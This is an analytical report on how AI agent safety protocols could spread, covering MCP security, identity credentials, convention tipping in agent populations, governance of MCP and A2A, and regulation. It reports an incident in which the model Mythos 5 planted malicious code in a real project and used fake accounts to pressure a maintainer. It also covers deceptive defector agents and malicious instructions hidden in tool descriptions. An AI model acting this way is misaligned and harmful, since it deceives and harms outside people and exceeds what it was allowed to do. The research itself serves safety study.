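The retained registration method and the rejected launch repair both fit their argument, because concern for existing users limited the designers' options or would have made the repair difficult. The survey by Zhou and colleagues shows that many servers were insecure, but researchers would need to repeat it to learn whether the problem is growing, and track how many servers lack an available protection. They should also give more weight to servers that many people use or that hold sensitive data, since an insecure server running an abandoned demonstration matters much less than one holding a company's customer database.

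MCP's short history also gives some reason for optimism. Its designers revised the authorisation rules three times in 2025, whereas most of the web remained unencrypted for many years after HTTPS became a standard. Installations are concentrated in a few packages, so fixes to those packages could reach many users of local servers. They would help remote servers less, because each operator has to fix its own.

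Besides slow adoption, another obstacle is that some protections don't exist yet. Bucknall and colleagues note that MCP's specification still lacks many important security features. They add that some attacks exploit the language model itself, for example through malicious instructions in a tool's description. Even a server that has proved its identity can send such instructions. Developers update the models every few months, which could make agents better at resisting these attacks or expose them to new ones, even if the protocol stays the same.

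## What happens when only some AI agents follow the rules?

For years, agents that follow a safety protocol will probably work alongside agents that don't. To see how mixed groups behave, researchers have built small populations of language-model agents. Some experiments test arbitrary conventions, which agents lose nothing by following, while others give each agent a reason to cheat.

### How agents settle on a convention

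Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent saw a record of its own last five turns but wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

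With three of the four language models, the whole group agreed on one letter by round 15. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. Agents almost always repeated a letter that matched their partner's and usually switched after a mismatch, so a letter's small early lead grew. Some letters won much more often than others, even when agents tested alone had shown no preference.

Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents to groups that had agreed on one of two letters. The committed agents always chose the other letter. Once they made up a large enough share of the group, the other agents switched too. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. With one model, groups that started on the less favoured letter abandoned it without any committed agents. A similar experiment with people had found a threshold of 25%.

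In the economic tipping-point model, the threshold depends on costs and benefits. Here both letters earn the same reward, so the threshold depends on how the language model responds to its recent history. A safe message format that models readily adopt might therefore need few early adopters, while one they tend to stop using might not last even after every agent has adopted it.

### Stable against one rival but not another

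*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured these thresholds for every pairing of eight conventions. It tested four open-weight models and used a mathematical model to predict what large populations would do. In one DeepSeek population, a committed minority of 3% could move everyone from one convention to another, but moving everyone back took more than 63%. Some changes happened spontaneously, and others were impossible however many committed agents took part.

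A convention can therefore resist one rival and give way easily to another. Flint and colleagues argue that a convention may be less stable than its resistance to a direct challenge suggests, because a group may move to a third convention and from there to the one an attacker wants. Fewer than 10% of detours with a single intermediate step needed fewer committed agents in total than the direct change, but some detours made a change possible that no direct challenge could achieve. Defenders could also use a detour to move a population away from a harmful convention, although a badly timed attempt might leave the population with a convention that nobody intended.

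Merely making a third option available also changed the thresholds, sometimes in the attacker's favour. This could matter for agent protocols, which often keep an old method available for compatibility. We can't tell from the study how much it matters, because all its conventions carried the same reward. A real safety protocol takes resources to run, and the insecure alternative may take fewer.

### One defector among cooperators

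Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, tested groups of four agents that shared a resource such as a fishery. In each of up to 12 rounds, the agents discussed what to do and then decided how much to take. The resource recovered if they didn't take too much. The researchers compared cooperative groups with groups in which one agent planned to exploit the others.

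| Model | Average rounds survived, all four cooperative | Average rounds survived, one uncooperative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When one agent in four defected, the fishery lasted half as long, even in the best groups. With the weakest model, the defector made no difference because the cooperative agents had already ruined the fishery in the first round.

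Software drafted several plans for the defector, picked the one that scored best on criteria including gain, persuasiveness and difficulty of detection, and revised that plan after every round. Agents that lied about their intentions did damage more slowly than agents that simply took too much.

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) found that some groups could include a defector and still cooperate. Its agents came from six model families and decided how many of their 20 tokens to contribute to the group. Qwen agents defected completely when left to themselves. Yet when one Qwen agent joined four Claude agents, cooperation stayed at 99.5% for 20 rounds without enforcement. The agents saw only anonymous labels, so the Qwen agent was probably responding to what the others did. Without enforcement, though, this influence worked "only up to a point".

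The two results are compatible because the Qwen agent was free to follow the majority, whereas the defector in the fishery had a plan that software renewed every round. Seeing other agents follow the rules can lead an agent with no fixed aim to do the same, but it won't stop an attacker.

Agents with a fixed aim can also help a group. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), cooperation declined over ten rounds when no agent was committed to it. The decline almost stopped when 10% of the agents were committed cooperators, and cooperation rose slowly when 20% were. GPT-4.1 agents cooperated the most at first, but their cooperation also declined the fastest without committed cooperators, so a group's early behaviour may be a poor predictor of its later behaviour.

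### Do sanctions work on agents?

People often contribute more to a common pool when others can punish free-riders. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared people and agents in a game where players contribute tokens to a common pool. When players could pay to punish one another, people's final-round contributions rose by about 12 tokens, while agents' fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Agents that contributed more were also punished more, which defeats the purpose of punishment.

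In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents chose each round between a group whose members could reward or punish one another and a group without sanctions. Models trained to reason at length before answering tended to free-ride. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) reports that traditional models in this experiment contributed 69–94% and reasoning models 27–63%, and that the reasoning models explicitly reasoned their way towards free-riding. The reasoning models were OpenAI's o1 and o3 series, which are now old, but most current agents also use models that reason.

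An elected manager seems to work better than punishment by peers. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, all six mixtures of models reached 99–100% cooperation under a manager, and even a group of only Grok and Qwen, which both defect by themselves, reached 88%. But the experiments on the two methods differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole difference in results to the manager.

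Starting conditions matter too. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) gave agents altruistic or selfish instructions and let them punish each other and vote on a shared norm. Populations that were half altruistic and half selfish didn't consistently do best, partly because agents tended to stick to the norm they started with.

### What laboratory populations can't show

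These thresholds may not hold for deployed agents. The naming games used copies of a single model, paired at random, whereas companies use different models and choose their partners. Points and tokens are also a poor substitute for money. A company that loses money because its agent cooperates can rewrite the agent's instructions or replace it, a risk no agent in these games faced.

The thresholds also vary with the model and the size of the group. Flint and colleagues warn that changing models could give a population new weaknesses. A safety convention might therefore become easier to overturn after a routine model update, even if nobody has changed the protocol. Crawley and Tanaka (2026) argue on theoretical grounds in *Ecology of AI Agents* that agent populations can grow by adding copies, and that tests on a small group can't guarantee that a larger one is safe.

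The experiments are more useful for deciding what to test. They show that a group of agents can behave differently from its individual members, and that one persistent defector can do harm far out of proportion to its share of the population.

### How agents differ from cars

The traffic experiments worked partly because the drivers around the automated cars weren't trying to keep the jam going. A hostile operator can read an agent protocol and refuse to follow it, or follow it until a deal makes cheating worthwhile.

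Copies of an agent are also cheap, whereas buying hundreds of cars to influence traffic would cost millions. Suppose a population of 1,000 agents would switch to a new convention once agents committed to it made up 25% of the total. An attacker could reach that share by adding 333 copies of one committed agent. If the threshold were 2%, about 20 copies would be enough.

The copies can use different names, so other agents may mistake 333 accounts with one owner for 333 independent customers who happen to agree. Faking that many registered cars would be much harder.

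Finally, an agent may do things that its own operator doesn't want. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI's October *Incident Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. According to the report, a maintainer spotted and rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

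AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and agents took unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5. The tenth involved an OpenAI model. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents reused the accounts it left behind.

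These runs don't show how often agents would do this in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the misuse filters. It hadn't specifically told the agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits.

But the unusual conditions don't fully excuse the model. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper found similar results in models from other companies.

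A verified identity would have accurately linked this agent to AISI, a reputable public body. But it wouldn't have helped anyone predict what the agent did, and the agent could have left it off the fake accounts. Code review by a person was the defence that worked, and it protects a project whatever protocols its contributors use.

### How much does passing a check prove?

Suppose a share p of agents comply with a protocol and always pass a check of their credentials. The others pass with probability f, because they forge credentials or the check is faulty. An agent that passes is compliant with probability p / (p + (1 − p)f).

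Suppose a check passes every compliant agent and 10% of noncompliant ones. If 500 out of 1,000 agents comply, those 500 pass along with 50 noncompliant agents, so 91% of the agents that pass are compliant. If only 100 comply, 90 noncompliant agents also pass, and the compliant share drops to 53%. Passing the same check is therefore much weaker evidence of compliance when few agents comply.

| Share of agents that comply | f = 50% | f = 10% | f = 1% |
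|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 92% |
| 50% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% | over 99% |

Early adopters of a credential rarely meet a partner that has one, and they have less reason to trust it when they do. To be 95% sure that a partner is compliant at 10% adoption, they would need a check that lets through fewer than 0.6% of non-compliant agents. At 50% adoption, the check could let through about 5%.

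The problem is worse if agents are easy to copy, because one that fails can try again under another name. In the case where 100 agents comply, suppose each of the other 900 makes ten attempts. They pass 900 of their 9,000 attempts, so only 10% of the partners that pass are compliant. Linking each credential to a legal owner would limit retries, provided owners can't easily set up new companies.

The formula also assumes that compliant agents stay compliant. If one in 20 of them later departs from its instructions, as Mythos 5 departed from its intended task, the 91% falls to 86%.

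### Why careful agents may lose business

Safety checks take computing power and time. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) argues that careful agents may therefore lose out to careless ones, leading to a race to the bottom. Economists call this adverse selection when it happens because buyers can't tell good quality from bad and so won't pay extra for good quality.

Suppose a careful agent's work is worth 100 to a customer and costs 80 to provide, while a careless agent's work is worth 60 and costs 50. Customers who can't tell them apart will pay only the average value they expect. If half of the agents are careful, customers will pay 80, and the careful agents just break even. If fewer are careful, the careful agents lose money on every job and start to leave. The average then falls further, until only careless agents are left, charging 60. Each careful job would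 have created a gain of 20, compared with 10 for a careless one.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let careful agents charge more. They admit this is difficult, because it isn't always possible to estimate the costs and risks of a complex task in advance.

A certificate also has to be hard enough for careless agents to get. Suppose it raises the cost of each careful job from 80 to 85, and 10% of agents are careful. If 10% of careless agents also obtain the certificate, only 53% of certified agents are careful. Customers will then pay about 81 for certified work, so careful agents still lose money. If only 5% of careless agents obtain it, customers will pay about 88, and careful agents can stay in business.

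Another remedy is to charge agents for the harm they cause, but this works only if the agents or their operators change their behavior in response. In *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) simulated small groups that mixed honest, opportunistic and deceptive agents. Charging the agents for all the harm they caused cut total welfare from +262 to −67 without making their interactions any safer. Most of these agents followed fixed scripts, so they paid the charge and behaved as before. Real operators would have a reason to change their agents.

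Strict rules also cut welfare by more than 40% without improving safety in these simulations. The rules may not explain all of that loss, because only three of the seven agents in the strict scenario were honest, compared with three of five in the baseline.

The argument about adverse selection is weaker when customers can judge the work. A company that uses the same agent every week will learn whether it makes expensive mistakes. Careful agents are at the greatest disadvantage in one-off dealings and when the harm falls on someone other than the customer.

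### When can compliant agents deal only with each other?

Compliant agents could agree to deal only with each other, so that a careless agent couldn't win their business by charging less. Tomašev and colleagues propose something similar on a larger scale, in which markets admit only agents with a verified owner and exclude those that break trust.

Members can refuse to deal with outsiders more easily when other members offer the same services. Suppose 10% of agents belong to the club. If 20 agents offer a service that a member needs, the chance that at least one of them is a member is 88%. If only three offer it, the chance is 27%. A club that is still small could therefore work for common services such as translation, but not for a task that only a few specialists can do. Jobs that need several services are also harder to keep within the club. If a job needs four services and 20 agents offer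 each one, the chance of finding a member for all four is about 60%.

The club grows if staying out would cost outsiders more than joining. Suppose a supplier makes a profit of 200 a year and joining costs 30 a year. If members provide a tenth of that profit, being shut out costs the supplier 20, so it stays out. If they provide a fifth, being shut out would cost it 40, so it joins. Members then have one more supplier to choose from, which makes membership more attractive to other buyers.

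If a club's members already get everything they need from each other, the club has little to offer newcomers. To grow, it has to keep buying from outsiders, or at least offer them business on condition that they join. It could start by requiring membership only for risky work, such as handling payments, so that members don't have to give up all their outside partners at once.

A group of rule-following agents that wins valuable business also attracts impostors. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents deposit money before taking on high-stakes tasks and forfeit it if an independent overseer finds them malicious or negligent. With a deposit of 100, an attacker would have to tie up 100,000 to run 1,000 fake members, while an honest operator with one agent would tie up 100 and eventually get it back. However, large deposits would also keep out honest operators who can't afford them.

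The club will stay small if cheating is easy, if its members need rare specialists, or if outsiders have plenty of other customers. Existing members may also want to keep it small, since a scarce certificate lets them charge more. Members would still be safer dealing with each other, but careless and hostile agents could keep trading with everyone else.

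## Who could get nearly all AI agents onto a safety protocol?

Nobody has as much power over AI agents as regulators have over airliners or browser makers have over websites, but several parties have some.

| Party | What it controls | Whom it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | How their models behave | Users of other models, and anyone who modifies a downloaded one |
| Makers of development kits | The default settings of new agents and tools | Developers who change the defaults or write their own code |
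| Cloud companies | Agents on the computers they rent out | Agents on users' own machines |
| Payment companies | Purchases through their networks | Agents that don't buy anything |
| Websites and tool servers | Access to their own services | Agents that pass as people |
| Large buyers | The agents they buy | Companies that don't sell to them |
| Insurers | The price and terms of cover | Operators without insurance |
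| Courts | Damages after harm has happened | Operators that victims can't identify |
| Governments | Companies within their borders | Foreign and hidden operators |

### Defaults and refusals

Model developers and kit makers can act without waiting for an agreement. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests to websites, so a site that checks the signature can tell the agent from an impostor. Bucknall and colleagues suggest three further steps, modelled on the spread of HTTPS. Free tools could scan and certify MCP servers automatically, the official kits could warn users about uncertified servers, and large companies or public agencies could require certification for critical servers. All three steps need a finished standard, and MCP's is still incomplete. MCP's official registry relies on its community for moderation and has postponed scanning servers' code until a later version.

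Google Cloud gives each agent on its platform an identity tied to the environment it runs in, so a thief can't use a stolen credential elsewhere. Alibaba Cloud sells an identity service too. Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform combines software controls on an agent's identity and authority with optional hardware monitoring, according to *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026). But many people run agents on their own computers, often under their own user accounts, and NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* predicts that this will continue.

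A website can refuse unverified agents only if it recognises them as agents. NIST warns that users commonly share their passwords with agents, and that a business may then struggle to tell the agent from the user. Refusing unverified agents therefore gives their owners a reason to disguise them. NIST reports a broad view that, for consumers, the "secure path" also has to be the "easy path". FIDO, which develops login standards, is in the early stages of exploring credentials that would link an agent to its user.

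Card companies made online shops adopt HTTPS, and they could do something similar for agents. In October 2025 Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which helps shops distinguish approved shopping agents from malicious bots. A card company could go further and make shops bear the loss when a customer disputes a purchase made by an unverified agent.

### Insurers and courts

An insurer can charge more to cover agents that lack a protocol, or refuse to cover them. It may also gain when a client's safety measure protects others it insures. For example, the earlier filter against malicious instructions costs 30, saves the agent's own operator 10, and saves other operators 60 in total. If one insurer covers all such losses for a share s of operators, each client's filter cuts its payouts by 10 + 60s. That is more than 30 once s exceeds a third, so the insurer could pay for its clients' filters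 and still save money. A smaller insurer would lose money by doing this, because most of the benefit would go to its competitors.

Courts act only after someone has suffered harm and found somebody to sue, but the threat of damages can change what careful companies do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most other tug companies didn't supply radios either, but the court didn't accept that as an excuse.

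A weather radio, however, helps a tug even if no other tug carries one. An operator sued for lacking a pairwise safety measure could reply that the measure would have made no difference because the other agent didn't have it. Courts are therefore better placed to encourage measures that help an operator acting alone, such as keeping logs, than to get a pairwise protocol started.

### NIST's work on agent identity

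Buyers, insurers and courts could more easily demand good practice if an official body had written it down. NIST launched a programme to help with this in February 2026. On its project page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, NIST promises to support "industry-led technical standards and open protocols" so that agents can work together securely. NIST holds technical meetings and looks for gaps in existing standards, but it isn't writing compulsory rules.

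(The centre within NIST that runs the initiative has since changed its name, and now uses "super intelligence", or SI, where it used to write "AI". DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, trace the new wording to President Trump. The "SI agents" in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) are models equipped with tools, in other words ordinary AI agents.)

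The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that shows companies how to apply security standards, handles the work on identity. In February it published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper about a possible project. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session about the results.

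By November the NCCoE was planning to demonstrate how to identify agents and control what they may do. On its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, it was still asking for comments on the project's scope, feasibility and value.

NIST has meanwhile published advice in a post, *Back to the Future*, which says that early users of agents are putting features ahead of security, for example by giving agents permanent keys that work for anyone who obtains them. Existing standards allow short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. NIST also warns against asking people to approve too many actions, because they start clicking "allow" without thinking. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October.

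The project mainly concerns organisations that control their own agents. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes its subject as agents that can access enterprise systems. NIST acknowledges that businesses have little or no control over the identity of agents that consumers bring to them.

The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks aren't binding but often influence regulators' expectations and purchasing standards. Contracts are therefore a likely way for NIST's advice to become widely adopted. The US government could set an example as a buyer, but it isn't ready. Doug Cossa, an intelligence official who wants agents to have digital IDs, said in August that the government had no unified system for establishing AI agents' identities across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital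 IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### Laws, proposed laws and the Paris Call

In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI before it, and none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. These powers concern models and their developers, not the protocols agents use with each other.

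One of the three, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, could still encourage agent protocols indirectly by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A developer facing liability claims would want good logs and a reliable way to stop an agent, even if the law didn't mention either.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetimes. This creates demand for logs, but the Act doesn't specify a format that would let investigators combine logs from different companies' agents.

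China is closer to a national agent protocol. Its internet regulator published a guide in 2026 that calls for a central platform where anyone could look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities, protocols and compliance certificates. A Chinese standards committee is drafting national standards for agents' identity codes, registration, credentials and authentication. The guide and draft standards aren't mandatory yet, and few Chinese carmakers followed the voluntary standards for C-V2X vehicle communication.

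Voluntary international commitments can be adopted faster than laws because they require less. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

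Shared alerts could eventually support a reputation pool that warns agents about strangers. But without a deadline, each signatory can wait for the others to start, which is how pairwise and threshold measures stall. Google's absence is especially important because it develops models, runs a cloud business and created A2A.

### Who governs MCP and A2A?

MCP and A2A both belong to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), so a safety default set there could reach more agents than most national laws. Companies pay for membership in tiers. The top tier already has the eight members its charter allows: Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

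Each of the eight appoints one person to the governing board, which controls the budget and reviews proposals for new projects. The second tier shares a single seat, and the lower tiers have none. Only the eight appoint members to the technical committee.

For the first three years, top-tier members that have contributed projects can veto new rules, additional projects, changes to the charter and any increase in the cap. These members are Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, according to Bucknall and colleagues, who found neither the cap nor the three-year start-up period in comparable foundations.

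The veto doesn't cover the contents of MCP itself. Two lead maintainers have the final say over its direction, and a group of six core maintainers makes technical decisions. The lead maintainers serve for life, and only they can propose changes to the project's governance.

This concentration could get a safety measure adopted quickly. The eight include leading model developers, the three big American cloud companies, and Cloudflare, which protects many websites. If they agreed on a signed identity, they could put it into the kits, turn it on in their clouds, and have websites check for it. In the tipping model, that might take adoption past 30% before any legislature had voted.

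But the same small group could block a measure that would cost its members business. Bucknall and colleagues worry that the lead maintainers could favour their employers' products, hold back features that help competitors, or refuse a security measure. They don't claim that anyone has done so. They object that people who depend on MCP cannot remove those who control it, even though its own stewards say it is becoming critical infrastructure.

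By contrast, anyone can take part in the IETF, the internet standards body. A committee of ten randomly chosen contributors fills the senior posts, mostly for two-year terms, and twenty eligible participants can start a process to remove a leader.

Defenders of AAIF's arrangements can reply that a young protocol needs coherent direction while it grows fast, and that anyone unhappy can copy the code and start a rival. MCP's three revisions of its authorisation rules in a single year support the first point. Bucknall and colleagues answer that, apart from the three-year veto, nothing in the rules marks the concentration as temporary. A rival would also struggle, because many of the companies that might back it already support MCP.

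The IETF is an imperfect model too. Companies pay employees to take part as individuals, and the most influential tenth of contributors wrote 32–42% of its draft standards between 2010 and 2019. AAIF could keep a small group in charge but make that group easier to remove. PyTorch, a widely used AI software project, also has a leader with no fixed term, but a large majority of its core maintainers can vote that person out.

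### Models that anyone can run

Even if all eight companies agreed, they couldn't bind agents that use open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates that the best of these, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026. Someone who rejects a safety protocol therefore gives up only about three months of progress. A developer can train its open model to follow the protocol, but it can't stop users from retraining the model or changing the software around it.

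A rule can instead apply to the places where agents act, such as payment services. If the developers behind 80% of agents build in a protocol, hostile operators can use the other models, so the rule may stop none of them. But if the services handling 80% of online payments refuse agents without a valid credential, hostile operators without one are limited to the services that handle the remaining 20%, whatever model they use. Many will move there, so the protected services will gain more than the public as a whole.

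Strict checks at websites and banks would also shut out honest people who run their own models and have no trusted issuer. A free public issuer, like the one that helped HTTPS spread, would solve much of this. But it would need to confirm who owns an agent, which is harder than confirming who controls a website.

An agent can do some kinds of harm without any gatekeeper's approval. It can send fraudulent emails without going through a payment company, or break into a computer without requesting access. For these harms, the developer's safeguards and the victim's own defences matter more than any credential.

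### Rival national standards

Governments may also promote different protocols. NIST's initiative aims to help in "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", while China is writing its own identity standards. Technical bodies may be less divided. Flanagan surveyed work at the IETF and the W3C, which develops web standards, and found less direct duplication than one might expect.

Suppose two blocs have equal numbers of agents, and each bloc's identity system rejects the other's credentials. Even if every agent adopted its bloc's system, agents meeting at random could verify each other in only half of all encounters. But most business is local, and if 90% of encounters were within a bloc, that share would rise to 90%.

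The remaining 10% could cause more than 10% of the harm, because victims find it harder to sue or punish someone abroad. The blocs could keep separate standards and still accept each other's credentials, much as countries accept foreign passports. Each bloc would then have to trust the other's issuers, and software would have to read both formats.

### What a mandate could add

A mandate can solve the start-up problem without covering everyone. In the tipping model, a pairwise measure spreads by itself once more than 30% of agents have it. Suppose a government purchasing rule covers 8% of agents, and a separate rule for cloud companies covers 25%. If the two groups overlap only by chance, the rules together cover 31%, just enough for the remaining agents to adopt the measure voluntarily. If a mandate covered only 20%, each covered agent would take a loss of 10 and no others would join.

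Getting 30% of agents to adopt the filter against malicious instructions isn't enough, because an agent always gains by switching it off. A mandate for the filter would have to cover nearly all agents and remain in force.

Companies might welcome such a rule. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from UChicago News, describes a model of the race to build artificial general intelligence in which each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed as more competitors enter. All of the firms may prefer a slower and safer race, but none wants to slow down alone. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, one of the researchers behind the model, says firms may support regulation because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. The same reasoning could apply to an agent protocol that adds cost or delay.

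But a government can choose the wrong standard, or choose too early. In the 1980s, the European Community, national telephone authorities and companies including IBM backed a family of network standards called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). Committees wrote the specifications before anyone had built working versions. They had to reconcile so many interests that the specifications became too complex to implement easily. The rival protocols, TCP/IP, grew out of software that people were already using. By the early 1990s, many OSI committees were coordinating their work by email sent over TCP/IP. Bucknall and colleagues report that mandates to use OSI faded in both the United States and Europe.

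Work on agent identity is also still at an early stage. Flanagan (2026) writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the question of how to identify agents came up repeatedly at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco. One session, on tracing what agents do on someone's behalf, was an exploratory one of the kind the IETF holds before deciding whether to set up a working group. Flanagan also asks what identifying an agent means for the person it acts for. If every website could link an agent to its owner, a safety rule might also become a way to track people.

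### How a weak rule can backfire

A rule that is too weak can reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that work on a product one after the other. A general-purpose developer first chooses how much to invest in the technology's performance and safety. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use, such as health care, and may improve both. Each company pays for its own improvements, and they share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

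This simplified example uses invented numbers and leaves out performance. Each point of safety that a company adds raises total revenue by 20, which two companies split equally. Adding x points costs a company x². Without regulation, each company adds five points, because a sixth would cost it 11 and earn it 10.

| Minimum safety | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
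|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 10 | 75 | 75 |
| 8 for the specialist | 0 | 8 | 8 | 80 | 16 |
| 10 for the developer, 20 for the specialist | 10 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 100 |

In the second case, the developer knows that the specialist has to reach 8, so it does nothing and leaves the specialist to pay for all the safety. The specialist still makes a profit, so it stays in the market, but the rule has lowered safety from 10 to 8.

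In the third case, both companies invest more and earn more. Each wanted to invest more if it could rely on the other to do the same, and the rule guarantees that.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule will backfire if costs follow a quadratic pattern like this one and the companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. Such a rule sets a minimum no higher than the level the companies would have reached anyway. Rules that apply only to the developer don't backfire in the model.

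For agents, this is a reason not to place all the duties on the companies that deploy them. If a law required only those companies to check credentials, and set a low standard, the makers of models and kits might drop checks they would otherwise have built in. Anthropic already divides responsibility in a similar way for unsafe launches in MCP, where its position is that each application's developer should add the safeguards.

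The model leaves out much that matters for protocols. It treats safety as a single number that customers pay for, and it assumes that companies know the rule in advance and face strict penalties for breaking it. It doesn't include network effects, so it can't show whether a weak rule might still be worthwhile if it pushed a pairwise measure past critical mass. The result is also theoretical, and real developers may have other reasons to keep their products safe, such as their reputation.

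### Should the law name a technology?

A law could require agents to use a particular protocol, or it could require a result and let companies choose how to achieve it. The second kind of law could require that any agent making a payment have an owner the bank can identify, and that the bank be able to cut off the agent's access within five minutes.

Naming a technology in a law is risky when the technology changes quickly. A2A went from launch to an incompatible new version in about eleven months, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. A law with that delay that named the first version of A2A would have been out of date before it took effect. The proposed V2V mandate had a similar weakness because it built its technical requirements around one type of radio.

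If the law instead requires only a result, every agent may meet the legal standard and still be unable to check the credentials of agents that use other identity systems. A result-based rule for a pairwise measure must therefore also require that the systems work together. Regulators could test this by having each system check credentials issued by the others, and a standards body could update the test without a new law.

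How much the law needs to specify depends on who must cooperate. A bank can cut off an agent in whatever way suits its own systems, so the law only needs to set the five-minute limit. A stop signal that passes through five companies needs a format that all five understand, so a law would probably have to specify the format and who can replace it.
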